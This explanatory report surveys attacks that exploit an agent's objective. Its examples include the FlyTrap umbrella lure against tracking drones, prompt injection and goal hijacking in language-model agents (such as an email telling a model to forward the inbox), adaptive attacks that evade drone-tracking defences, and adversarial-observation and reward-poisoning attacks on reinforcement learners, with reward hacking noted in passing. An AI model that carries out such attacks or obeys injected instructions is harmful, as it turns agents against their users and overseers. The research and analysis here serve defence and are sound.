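# Attacks that turn an agent's own objective against it

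## What it means to turn an agent's objective against it

A camera drone that follows a person estimates its distance from how large the person looks in the picture, and it flies closer when the person looks smaller. In the FlyTrap attack, someone carries an object that makes them appear smaller to the drone than they are. This can draw the drone within reach while it is only trying to maintain its following distance.

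In an objective-exploiting attack, the attacker leaves the agent's goal unchanged but arranges the situation so that pursuing it does harm. Such attacks work on game-playing programs, chat models and agents that browse the web. Security researchers often group them with goal hijacking, in which the attacker gives the agent a new goal, and much of the work of defining them is distinguishing the two.

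### Agents, objectives, principals and proxies

An agent is a system that observes, chooses among actions, and acts to bring about some outcome. Security writing now tends to use the word more narrowly. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reserve it for systems built around a large language model that plans, calls software tools, acts, and adapts to the results. They describe this process as a loop of eight stages (perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation, reflection) and found that most published attacks target reasoning and action selection. The broad definition is still useful because much the same attack can work on a drone's control loop and on a language model with a browser.

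An agent's objective is whatever its choices tend to bring about or score well on. For the drone, it is a control target, say ten metres. For a program that learns by trial and error, it is a reward. For a language model, it may be a disposition learned in training or the task a user has just typed in. One system can have several of these objectives at once, which complicates the discussion later in this report.

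The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and what counts as harm depends on the principal's interests. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, ranks an agent's principals by whose instructions should take priority, with the developer first, then the operator, the user and finally the environment (web pages, documents and tool output). Counting a web page as a principal is odd, since nobody builds an agent to work for the pages it reads. The ranking is still useful because the developer and the user can want different things.

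A proxy is a measurable quantity that the agent pursues in place of what its principal wants. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that every metric is a proxy, as clicks are for what people like, test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime. They recount a case from Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a stroke and found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records showed a stroke only when someone had gone to a doctor, had the tests and received the billing code, so the model had largely learned who uses health care.

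### Three points of attack

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, start from what they call the simplest model of optimisation, "arg max": take a function from actions to scores and return the action with the highest score. With uncertainty added, it becomes

choice = the action *a* in *A* with the highest Σ *b*(*s* | *a*) · *U*(*s*), summed over outcomes *s*

where *A* is the set of actions open to the agent, *b*(*s* | *a*) is the probability it gives to outcome *s* if it takes action *a*, and *U*(*s*) is how well that outcome scores by its objective. "Belief" here means no more than the estimates an agent acts on, so a drone has beliefs too.

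Few real agents compute anything like this. A language model does not normally list its options and score them, and Demski and Garrabrant spend most of their paper on why this description fails for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The description is still a useful approximation of behaviour, and it shows how an outsider can influence an agent without changing its goal, by changing the agent's beliefs, available actions or payoffs.

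The obvious target is the agent's beliefs. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes traders who post orders they mean to cancel, so that other trading programs react to demand that does not exist. It also describes the less conspicuous option of hiding true evidence, for instance by making some trades in private venues, which helps when an attacker cannot fabricate data. The attack on the drone also targets beliefs. If the attacker's object halves the figure's apparent height, the drone reads ten metres as twenty and moves closer until it reads ten, at a true distance of five.

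Manheim's electricity example illustrates an attack on an agent's available actions. Some grids set output and prices with software that optimises by known criteria. An owner can time the maintenance of plants and lines to take options away from that software and shift the price in the owner's favour, as Enron did legally. This can work even if all the software's information is accurate.

Attacks on payoffs are harder to classify. An attacker can change what an action really leads to, as when a trader makes genuine purchases to start a price movement that other programs then join. Manheim separates this from the fake orders because the market has in fact moved, although the victims also misread why. If a program is still learning, an attacker can tamper with the rewards it receives, which researchers call reward poisoning. This exploits the learner's objective, since the learner does the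 attacker's work by seeking reward, but it also hijacks the trained program, which ends up with a disposition its developer never wanted. An attacker who simply overwrites the stored reward function exploits nothing, and Manheim classifies that as "goal co-option", along with tampering with the victim's output.

### The different-objective test

An attack works through an agent's objective if the same input would not steer an agent with a different objective but the same sensors, abilities and information. For example, the shrunken figure moves the drone when its objective is to follow at ten metres, but would not move it if its objective were to hover over one spot.

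In this test, an attack counts as steering the agent only if it moves the agent towards the outcome the attacker wanted, since almost any input changes behaviour somehow. The replacement objective should be an ordinary one, and the tester should preferably try several, because an agent whose only aim is to do nothing would resist nearly every lure, and its resistance would show very little. The tester also has to say beforehand which objective they are replacing.

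A decoy flare passes easily. A heat-seeking missile turns towards the flare because the flare burns hot, and the same seeker set to steer towards cool objects would ignore it. Which point of attack the flare uses is harder to say. If the missile's objective is to hit aircraft, the flare gives it a false belief. If the objective is to fly at the strongest heat source, the missile is quite right about where the heat is, and the fault lies in heat as a proxy for aircraft. For a device this simple there may be no fact that settles the matter. (The "attacker" here is a pilot trying to stay alive; the word carries no verdict on who is in the right.)

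Shining a laser into a drone's camera blinds it whether it is following, mapping or delivering. Changing its objective wouldn't protect it, so this is plain disruption. But suppose the attacker knows that this model lands when it loses its picture, and blinds it above his own yard to make it land there. A drone programmed to climb and fly home instead would escape. This second attack uses the same laser but differs from the first because it relies on an objective the drone has for emergencies.

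An email that tells a language model to ignore its instructions and forward the inbox is a case of prompt injection, in which instructions placed in content the model reads lead it to do something its user did not ask for. If the model obeys, it hardly matters whether the user wanted the email summarised, translated or sorted, so the attack counts as goal hijacking. The attack does exploit an objective if we count the model's trained disposition to follow instructions, since a model without that disposition would have carried on summarising. But nearly every attack on an instruction-following model exploits this disposition, so counting it would leave almost no way to tell the two kinds of attack apart. For language-model agents, the test should usually treat the user's task as the objective. A false login page then passes the test, because it works on an agent whose task seems to require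 logging in but not on one that only has to count the pictures.

In the last case, the user hides his purpose. A burglar asks a model about locks and says he is taking a locksmith's course. The attack relies on the model's helpfulness, since a model that refused to discuss locks at all would give him nothing, and it works by giving the model a false belief. The case is awkward because the user is one of the model's principals, and by his interests nothing has gone wrong. The harm appears only when judged by the interests of the developer, whom Chu ranks above the user, or of the people whose houses the burglar enters. The case also overlaps with the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. In the pure form, however, the model was trained to grant the request as described, so the attacker has no refusal to overcome.

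### Harm with no attacker

Something can pass the test without being an attack. Manheim retells the story of two pricing programs on Amazon that each set a price by a fixed rule and together drove the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Giving either program another objective would have stopped the spiral, but there was no attacker. Manheim treats it as an instance of "accidental steering". He also notes that readers commenting on the original blog post saw how someone could use badly built pricing rules on purpose to get a discount. That would be an attack, because someone would be arranging the input to exploit what the agent does in pursuit of its goal.

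From outside, an attack on an agent's objective can look identical to a poor objective failing by itself. Google took hours spent on YouTube as a sign that viewers were happy. Thomas and Uminsky report that Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, thinks this rewarded conspiracy theories, because people who distrust the rest of the media keep watching. That can happen without any outside manipulation. In one week of April 2019, Chaslot collected 84,695 videos and found that the Russian state outlet RT was an extreme outlier in how many different channels led to it through recommendations. He inferred that Russians had become good at manipulating the algorithm. He may be right, but a poor proxy might also produce such a lopsided count without manipulation, and the RT video in question drew only about 55,000 views.

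### Adversarial Goodhart

Goodhart's law gives a general reason why someone would study what an agent is after. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define the effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four ways this can happen. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise; pushing the proxy to extremes leaves the region where it tracked the goal; intervening can break the causal link between them. In the fourth, adversarial variant, someone with different goals causes the collapse. Pursuing a proxy gives other people a reason to tie their own aims to it. For example, if a shopping agent picks whatever has the best reviews, sellers have a reason to buy reviews.

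Their model of this is short, though the names need care: the "regulator" is the party pursuing the proxy (the victim, in an attack) and the "agent" is the outsider. Write

regulator's metric = regulator's goal + *X*

outsider's metric = outsider's goal × *X*

and take *X* to be noise centred on zero. The outsider sees the regulator's metric, chooses a metric of its own, and moves first, favouring states of the world where that metric is high. On its own this gets the outsider nowhere. The product is high when both factors are large and positive, but equally when both are large and negative, and in the second sort of state the outsider's goal does badly. Then the regulator steps in and keeps only states where its own metric is high. Those tend to be states with a large positive *X*. The regulator has thrown out the very states that were bad for the outsider, and what survives serves the outsider's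 goal. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the outsider's metric need not be any use without the regulator's action. The victim's selection does the work.

Manheim's later paper has a companion model in which the victim sees only a noisy reading of what it wants, while the opponent can see how noisy each case is. The opponent steers the victim towards the noisiest cases, and the victim picks those with the highest readings, which are the most inflated by chance.

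The category also includes "cobra effects", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In these cases, the party pursuing the proxy creates the opposing motive itself by paying people according to the measure.

Adversarial Goodhart has a second sense that is easily confused with this one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term for a trained model that manipulates the proxy used to train it, which its authors thought their own models were too weak to do. Demski and Garrabrant are likewise concerned with adversaries that a powerful search produces internally. In an objective-exploiting attack, the adversary is external and the agent is the victim. Demski and Garrabrant's observation that an adversary does not want to start manipulating until testing is over still applies,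 so a proxy can look sound until deployment.

This seems obviously right as an account of motive, but it does not cover every attack. The argument depends on a gap between proxy and goal, and an attacker can sometimes succeed without one, either by feeding false evidence to an agent that pursues exactly what its principal wants or by making an offer or threat that involves no deception.

### Where the taxonomies draw the line

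Of the works that classify attacks on agents, Manheim's most clearly separates spoofing an agent's inputs from co-opting its goal. The newer taxonomies, written for language-model agents, mostly use other criteria.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, released a top ten for agents in December 2025 with "Agent Goal Hijack" in first place. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, illustrate it with EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. Tool misuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents have separate entries. None of the ten headings names an agent that keeps its goal and does harm by pursuing it, though the first entry seems broad enough to cover some of these cases. According to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, an account of the list in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the concern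 extends to manipulation of an agent's task selection and "decision pathways", and the methods include deceptive tool outputs. But a tool that gives a false fare to an agent looking for the cheapest flight doesn't hijack the agent's goal, because the attack works only if the agent keeps pursuing it.

The "confused deputy", an older idea from computer security, comes closer. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer guide to threats, describes it as an agent that has more privileges than the user and is tricked into misusing them. But the idea concerns whose authority the agent is using, and it applies whether or not the agent's goal has changed.

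In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal hijacking from "reasoning-path manipulation". Goal hijacking redirects an agent "toward an attacker-controlled or unintended goal", while reasoning-path manipulation tampers with the evidence and cues along the way and leaves the reasoning looking plausible. Most objective-exploiting attacks on language models would count as reasoning-path manipulation. Some would instead count as specification gaming, where an agent meets the letter of a success criterion but violates its intent. The review treats specification gaming as a security matter when someone can manipulate the criterion or the feedback. The word "unintended" in the definition of goal hijacking makes the distinction less clear, since an agent lured into a harmful step has arguably taken up an unintended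 subgoal.

Chu puts planning hijacking and reward hacking (scoring well on a reward in ways its designer did not intend) in a single "cognitive" layer. Chu traces every surveyed attack on the tool layer to "principal trust inversion," in which the agent treats input from the environment as if it had high authority. This diagnosis fits injected commands well, but it fits less well when the environment supplies false facts and no commands. An agent could rank its principals perfectly and obey no commands from web pages, yet still type a password into a fake page because its user's task appeared to require it.

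*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) mixes the two kinds of attack most thoroughly. Its "attacks on intent" include both injecting instructions and causing a system to optimise a proxy that differs from the defender's real aim. Dykstra's own example shows why the two should be treated separately. A security agent told to "reduce alert volume" may suppress noisy signals that matter, and an intruder can exploit that. If the agent were told to investigate every alert instead, the intruder would lose that opening. An injected command to delete the logs would work on either version, if the agent obeys injected commands at all. A filter that looks for commands might catch the injection, but it would miss a stream of ordinary, noisy alerts because they contain no commands.

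## Drawing a tracking drone towards its target

A drone that follows a person takes only measurements from the scene in front of it, not instructions, so an attacker cannot command it through the scene. FlyTrap instead falsifies one of those measurements, the person's apparent size.

### How the drone keeps its distance

The user draws a box round a person on the controller's screen, and the image inside the box becomes the template. In each later frame, a neural network called the tracker searches for the best match to the template. It proposes several boxes, each with a position, width, height and confidence score, and outputs the one with the highest score. Separate software turns that box into flight commands. When the box drifts off centre, the drone turns, moves sideways or changes height until the box is central again. The drone flies forward when the box is smaller than it was at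 the start and backs away when it is larger.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the most widely adopted way for camera-guided drones to control their distance. According to the slides for Xie and colleagues' conference talk, keeping a constant distance leaves room to react to sudden movements, prevents collisions, and keeps the person large enough in the picture to track. So the loop is partly a safety device, and FlyTrap exploits it much as a false obstacle exploits a self-driving car's caution.

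But box size is a good proxy for distance only while the person stays the same size and the box stays on the person. The first condition can fail without an attacker, since a controller that relied on box size alone would move closer to someone who crouched. FlyTrap instead causes the second condition to fail.

The attacker is the person the drone is following. He opens an umbrella with a special pattern, holds it in front of his upper body and points it at the drone. The tracker then puts its box round a small patch of the umbrella instead of the man. The controller receives a smaller box, just as it would if he had walked away, so the drone flies forward.

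Flight software acts on a box only if the tracker's confidence score is high enough, so a pattern that merely disrupted tracking would not bring the drone any closer. Xie and colleagues therefore optimised the pattern to keep confidence high throughout as well as to make the box small.

### Where the drone comes to rest

How close the drone comes follows from the pinhole camera model, in which an object of length *s* at distance *d* covers

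*p* = *f* · *s* / *d*

pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length. Say the person has height *h* and the drone starts at distance *d*₀. The box is then *f* · *h* / *d*₀ pixels tall, and the drone will move so as to keep it that tall. Now an umbrella of length *u* goes up, and the tracker's box covers only a fraction *r* of that length. (Xie and colleagues call *r* the shrink rate, so a lower rate means a smaller box.) At distance *d* the false box is *r* · *f* · *u* / *d* pixels tall. It grows as the drone approaches, and the drone stops once the box is back to its original size:

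*r* · *f* · *u* / *d* = *f* · *h* / *d*₀

The focal length cancels. Writing λ for *u* / *h*, the resting distance is

*d* = λ · *r* · *d*₀

If the drone starts at 12 m and the false box covers a quarter of the umbrella's length, the drone stops at 3 m when the umbrella is as long as the person is tall (λ = 1). An umbrella is usually shorter than its owner, which brings the drone closer. With λ = 0.6, it stops at 1.8 m.

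Xie and colleagues define both *r* (the false box over the visible umbrella) and λ as ratios of areas, but their proof mistakenly treats them as ratios of lengths. A box with a quarter of the area has half the height, so if 0.25 is a ratio of areas, the drone stops at 6 m, not 3 m. With both quantities as ratios of areas, the formula becomes *d* = *d*₀ · √(λ · *r*). The drone is still drawn towards its target, and the distances measured outdoors do not depend on the formula. But the mistake affects how to read the digital results, which use areas. Xie and colleagues argue that a shrink rate of 0.5 already halves the tracking distance, whereas by area it would bring a drone from 12 m to about 8.5 m.

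On either reading, a fixed fraction pulls the drone only part of the way to the target. To bring it from 12 m to half a metre in one step, with λ = 1, the tracker would have to lock onto a patch one twenty-fourth of the umbrella's length, which the camera may barely resolve from 12 m away. The "progressive" version of FlyTrap avoids this limit by using a fraction that falls as the drone approaches. The drone keeps advancing as long as its present distance is greater than λ · *r* · *d*₀, where *r* is the value at its present position. Suppose *r* is 0.25 at 12 m, so that the drone heads for 3 m. If *r* is 0.1 at 3 m, the resting point becomes 1.2 m. If *r* is 0.04 at 1.2 m, the resting point becomes just under half a metre, within arm's reach.

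Xie and colleagues produced this effect by simulating the approach as a series of zoomed-in images and optimising one pattern across all of them. The resulting pattern is nested, so as the camera gets closer it resolves finer detail and the tracker settles on a smaller patch. They then filmed printed umbrellas with a phone at various distances. At short range, the fraction fell as the phone moved closer to the progressive pattern. It stayed about the same with the simpler pattern, because the tracker stayed on one patch of fixed size.

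### Earlier attacks on trackers

Researchers had shrunk a tracker's box before, but their aim was to build up errors until the tracker lost its target. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cooling-Shrinking Attack*, trained a network to add faint noise to video frames, which lowered the tracker's scores where the target was and shrank the box. In one of their examples, the box shrinks while the real target grows. A drone steering by that box would have flown forward, but they worked only with video.

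Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, came closer. They showed patterns on a television as a person walked in front of it, so that the tracker would lock onto the pattern and lose the person. They also described steering a drone by the centre and area of the tracker's bounding box, and tried the attack on a drone that followed people. The tracker locked strongly onto the pattern in 57 of 80 runs with a stationary drone, but in only 6 of 18 with a following one. They blame the lower rate on motion blur, changing light and reflections, and note that the drone's momentum often brought the tracker back to the person.

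An attack can succeed without fooling the detector in every frame. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) studies software that tracks several objects at once, such as the vehicles around a car. Across 20 video clips, fooling the detector for two or three consecutive frames was enough on average to hijack a track. By then the tracker has picked up a false velocity, so it struggles to match the real object to its track when the detector finds it again.

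The newest attack on drones of this kind changes whom the drone follows, not how far away it stays. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) uses sound to disturb the gyroscope in the camera's stabilising mount. The mount then corrects for a rotation that never happened, and the picture drifts. Because the tracker relies on objects moving smoothly between frames, it can jump from the target to an accomplice standing nearby. In simulation, it switched to the accomplice in 75.0% of trials and lost the target in another 18.6%. Bench and flight tests on a commercial drone succeeded 95.5% of the time. The main version is much harder to carry out than opening an umbrella, because someone has to attach a device to the drone beforehand.

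*Banshee* is a useful case for the different-objective test. A drone ordered to hover and film a field would shake under the same sound, but it would not follow the accomplice away. So the theft works through the drone's objective, even though it exploits an ordinary hardware weakness. The trials in which the drone simply lost its target are closer to blinding its camera.

### What the FlyTrap experiments found

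Xie and colleagues first pasted their patterns into aerial footage and ran four trackers on it. They counted a frame as a success if the tracker's box lay wholly inside the umbrella, its size was below one threshold and its score was above another. Because both thresholds are a matter of choice, they averaged the results over a range of values for each. This average is useful for comparing patterns, but it is not the probability of catching a drone.

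The progressive pattern scored 53.6% on average. For comparison, the researchers put a photograph of the person being followed on the umbrella, which needs no machine learning, and it scored 36.0%. The simpler FlyTrap pattern scored slightly worse than the photograph, at 33.9%. The progressive pattern also scored slightly lower than the photograph on one tracker (35.6% against 37.2%), but much higher on another (78.7% against 46.3%). Its advantage is clearer when both the person and the place are new (34.0% against 12.6%), as one might expect when the photograph shows somebody else.

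The outdoor tests used three distances. A net gun reaches about 9 m. At 6 m, an attacker can shine light into a drone's stereo cameras, a known trick. At 0.5 m, he can hit the drone with the umbrella.

| Test | Start | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried by hand, progressive pattern (two trackers) | 6–12 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carried by hand, simpler pattern (four trackers) | 6–12 m | 100% | 86–100% | 0% |
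| DJI Mini 4 Pro, in flight | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo, in flight | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1, in flight | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

For the tests in the first two rows, an operator carried the drone instead of flying it, both for safety and to make the distances easier to measure. The operator moved it forward until the false box had grown to its original size. The perfect scores at 9 m mean little, because the seven starting distances ran from 6 to 12 m, so some runs began within 9 m. The last column is much more informative. Every run with the progressive pattern ended within half a metre, and no run with the simpler pattern did. The formula predicts this difference because the fraction falls with the progressive pattern and stays fixed with the simpler one.

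Carrying the drone by hand removes speed, momentum and any collision avoidance. Wiyatno and Xu's results suggest that this could make the attack look more effective than it would be in flight, since their success rate fell by about half once the drone was following. The same may not happen with FlyTrap, because their drone's motion tended to return the tracker to the person, while FlyTrap draws the camera towards the pattern, which works better as the camera gets closer.

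The flights were a harder test because Xie and colleagues did not know what software the three commercial drones ran. Each drone made ten flights. Only one of the umbrellas worked, and it carried a simpler pattern that looks rather like a standing human figure. In the digital tests, too, the simpler patterns worked better on trackers they were not designed for (13.1% on average, against 4.0% for progressive ones). The progressive design, which reached half a metre in every hand-carried run, was therefore not the one that worked in the air. This is easy to miss because UC Irvine (2026), in its announcement of the research, describes the progressive strategy and the commercial results together.

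The crash figures also need careful reading, because the drones start at different distances. The two light drones follow from about 2 m, so to reach half a metre they must close to a quarter of their starting distance. The Mini 4 Pro starts at 12 m and would have to close to a twenty-fourth. A pattern that draws drones to a fixed fraction of their starting distance should not bring it that close. Xie and colleagues suspect that the light drones also lack some of the Mini's checks on the state of its tracking, and so chase the person, who appears smaller, too fast to stop.

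The researchers also tested whether the pattern was responsible. None of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten repeated tests, and another umbrella with brightness and contrast similar to the patterned one also had no effect. A recording of the Mini's control screen shows the tracking box on a small patch of the patterned umbrella while the drone descends and moves forward at 5 m/s.

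However, they report no flights with a photograph of a person on the umbrella, which would have been a natural comparison because the pattern looks like a person. The commercial trackers may simply have followed a picture of someone small. This would matter little to the drone's owner but more to a tracker's designer, because training a tracker to resist strange patterns would not help much if an ordinary picture also works.

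### Why a smooth lure looks normal

Several published defences check a vehicle's camera data for signs that something is wrong. Xie and colleagues tested three of them and prepared an adaptive attack for each, meaning an attack revised to get past that particular defence.

PercepGuard classifies a tracked object from the shape and movement of its last ten boxes. Here it raised an alarm whenever the result was not "pedestrian", which happened in 60.7% of the original attacks, averaged over the four trackers. When Xie and colleagues constrained the pattern so that the false box kept human proportions, the rate fell to 2.8%. During ordinary tracking, PercepGuard raised an alarm 0.7% of the time.

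VOGUES uses a separate person detector and a model of human posture, and compares their output with the tracker's. The revised attack reduced its alarm rate from 88.8% to 52.4%, but did not reliably evade it. However, an ordinary umbrella also set off the alarm 66.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% when there was no umbrella. An operator who ignored umbrella alarms would miss the attack, but acting on them would mean grounding the drone whenever it rained. The original VOGUES might do better, because Xie and colleagues had to adapt it from tracking many objects to tracking one and retrain its posture model, which was not public.

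VisionGuard monitors the drone's own motion for abrupt changes. In a flight simulator, the attack never triggered it, even at settings where ordinary following did. One attack sequence and one ordinary sequence are weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect.

All three defences depend on a disagreement between successive frames, between two models looking at the same frame, or between the drone's present and recent motion. A crude attack creates such a disagreement by making the box jump or giving it the proportions of a car. In a gradual lure, the box stays person-shaped and shrinks as it would if the person were walking away, while the drone moves forward at walking pace. The drone should follow a person who really is walking away, so a defence cannot treat this pattern of movement as suspicious. The two cases differ in the true distance to the target, which the boxes do not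 contain and which the drone would need a separate range sensor to measure.

Evading the checks weakened the attack fairly little. Against the tracker on which it worked best, the digital score fell from 78.7% to 76.8% with the PercepGuard constraint and to 69.4% with the VOGUES constraint. On one of the other trackers, the score rose. But these tests used recorded video and simulation. Xie and colleagues report no outdoor run with a pattern built to pass the checks, and nobody has yet shown an umbrella that both evades them and brings down a drone in flight.

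### The stalker's drone

A woman who brings down her stalker's drone is an "attacker" only in the technical sense, as is someone who releases a decoy flare. Xie and colleagues make this point about their own use of the word.

Drawing the drone in helps her more than hiding from it would. If the tracker loses her, the pilot can select her again on his screen. If she catches the drone in a net, it can't follow anyone, and its flight logs may identify the pilot. A smuggler who nets a border patrol drone benefits in the same way, and he can also take it apart to look for further weaknesses. In *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (Magill, 2026), Alfred Chen, one of the team's leaders, calls the discovery "a double-edged sword".

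Shaoyuan Xie, the lead author, went further in UC Irvine's announcement, saying that if control is that easy to seize, the use of autonomous drones in public, or by police and security services, "should be reconsidered". The evidence applies more directly to the stalker, because all three drones in the flight tests are consumer models that followed from 12 m or less. Xie and colleagues mention police drones with zoom cameras that can read a number plate from about 250 m. Zoom alone does not stop the lure from working, since the focal length cancels out of the formula, but a lure that halves the starting distance would still leave such a drone 125 m away. To bring it within range of a net gun, the false box would have to cover less than 4% of the umbrella's length (again with λ = 1).

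The umbrella has practical limits as self-defence too. She has to notice the drone, have the right umbrella with her, point it fairly accurately and stand still while the drone flies at her. In simulation, the effect held when the umbrella was up to about 10 degrees off target but had largely gone by 30. Against a drone that already hovers 2 m away, she might do nearly as well by stepping forward with an ordinary umbrella. She would not attract much attention with FlyTrap's umbrella. In a survey of 200 people, 79% saw nothing abnormal in using an umbrella on a dry day, and only ten picked FlyTrap's as the most suspicious of nine designs.

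The team reported the weakness to DJI and HoverAir before publishing. A fix would protect police drones and stalkers' drones alike, because the control loop works the same way regardless of who is flying the drone or why. A manufacturer could harden only the models it sells to police forces. Stalking victims would then be relying on a known fault in consumer drones for protection, and anyone with the right umbrella could use the same fault to crash a drone filming a family picnic.

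## Bait in reinforcement learning

An engineer wrote the rule that keeps a tracking drone at its distance, but in reinforcement learning a program works out its own rule by trial and error. At each step the program is in some state, such as a position on a board or the angles of a robot's joints. It takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and training searches for the policy that yields the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward *n* steps away is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ, so a reward of 1 five steps away counts as about 0.59.

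Researchers speak of "luring" a reinforcement learning agent when an attacker falsifies what it observes, tampers with its rewards while it learns, or plays against it under the rules of a game. The word fits some of these attacks much better than others, and an example with literal bait makes the difference easier to see.

### How much bait is enough

Suppose a goal worth 1 lies five steps away, and an attacker has set a trap two steps away with a bait worth δ inside it. The trap harms the agent's principal, but nothing in the reward reflects that harm. If the trap is final, the agent can have the bait or the goal but not both, and it does better with the bait when

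0.9² · δ > 0.9⁵, which means δ > 0.9³ = 0.729

If the agent can take the bait and then go on to the goal, arriving four steps late, the bait only has to make up for the delay:

0.9² · δ + 0.9⁹ > 0.9⁵, which means δ > 0.9³ · (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.25

A bait that refills can be even smaller. If it gives the agent a reward of δ every two steps for as long as the agent stays, the rewards are worth about 4.26 · δ in total, and a δ of 0.14 is enough to keep the agent there permanently.

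A more patient agent is harder to trap but easier to divert. With a discount factor of 0.99, luring the agent into a final trap takes a bait of 0.97, almost as much as the goal, while the four-step detour takes only 0.04, because the delay barely reduces the goal's discounted value. The bait required depends on whether the agent estimates that the trap is final. If the agent has never encountered a net gun, the attacker can capture it with a bait only large enough for a detour.

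If we ignore the net gun, the agent in this example makes no mistake, because the bait gives real reward and the agent collects it. The fault is in the reward function, which omits the harm, and adversarial Goodhart depends on this gap. The example also easily passes the different-objective test, since an agent that earned its reward in some other way would ignore the bait.

But the calculation only applies to an agent that takes the bait into account when planning, or that is still learning while the bait is there. A finished policy has fixed reactions, so if training ended before anyone placed the bait, the policy may ignore it, however much there is. An attacker who wants to steer a finished policy has to change what it observes.

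### Steering a finished policy with false observations

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) tried an early version of this, the "enchanting attack", on programs that play Atari games from the screen image. The attacker picks a target state some number of steps ahead. A separate network, trained on video of the game, predicts what the screen will look like after any sequence of moves. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end nearest the target, samples again from those, and repeats this for a few rounds to get a plan. The attacker then adds faint noise to the current image, computed so that the agent's network chooses the plan's first move. After each move, the attacker plans again from the new screen, so one failed step need not ruin the attack.

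For targets fewer than 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in the other two, where enemies appeared at random and made the prediction network less accurate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the same method could drive a car into an obstacle, but they produced their own targets by playing random moves from the starting point, so every target was within reach and none was especially bad for the agent.

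*RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to specify a target state. The attacker trains an "intention policy" to behave as he wants the victim to behave. This policy learns from pairs of short clips, with each pair labelled to show which clip is better. In the experiments, a script supplied between 1,000 and 9,000 labels per task. Meanwhile, a second network learns to add small disturbances to the victim's observations so that the victim's actions match the intention policy's as closely as possible. A third network, trained alongside them, learns which moments matter most and gives them more weight. The attacker doesn't need the victim's reward, but he does need a copy of the victim's network, because the training runs gradients through it.

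The victims were simulated robot arms, each trained on one of eight tasks such as opening a drawer or closing a tap. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to divert the arm to a place away from its proper target, and succeeded in 72.5% to 97.5% of episodes depending on the task. In the other set, the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of its task, and succeeded in 77.5% to 99%. Random disturbances of the same size almost never worked. Some of the results varied widely (one of the 72.5% averages has a standard deviation of 40 points). On two of the diversion tasks, an older attack did better when Bai and colleagues gave it the true reward for the behaviour they wanted. They also got a simulated cheetah to run backwards, though they show this in pictures and give no success rate.

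Both attacks would pass the different-objective test if it were applied mechanically. The attacker computes the noise for one particular network, and an agent trained for another job would have a different network and would probably react differently. But an agent trained for the *same* job from a different random start might also react differently. For learned policies, the test therefore needs a second comparison, with a newly trained agent that has the same objective. If the noise fails on that agent too, the objective does not explain why the attack worked. Neither paper reports this comparison.

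RAT made robot arms trained to open windows close them, and vice versa. These results suggest that the attacker could get much the same range of behaviour whatever the victim's objective was. This is close to the reverse of a lure, which works through the victim's objective.

Bai and colleagues describe a robot that collects coins and an attacker who wants it to run into a bomb. The attacker could bait the robot by making the bomb look like a coin, which should work on any coin-collecting robot that relies on vision. Their method, RAT, instead searches for a disturbance that makes this particular robot move towards the bomb. Both methods falsify what the robot observes, but only the false coin depends on the robot's objective.

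### Paying a learner to learn the wrong thing

An attacker who can reach an agent while it is still learning can put the bait directly into the reward. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this for Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), one for each action *a* in each state *s*. An estimate stands for the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step the agent moves the relevant estimate towards what it has just seen:

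new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) · *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α · (*r* + δ + γ · best *Q* in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate, γ the discount factor, *r* the true reward, and δ the amount, positive or negative, that the attacker adds to it. The only limit on δ is that |δ| ≤ Δ.

The running example is a row of five states, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. Each move subtracts 0.1 from its total reward, so the best policy is always to go right. The attacker wants the agent to walk left into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end.

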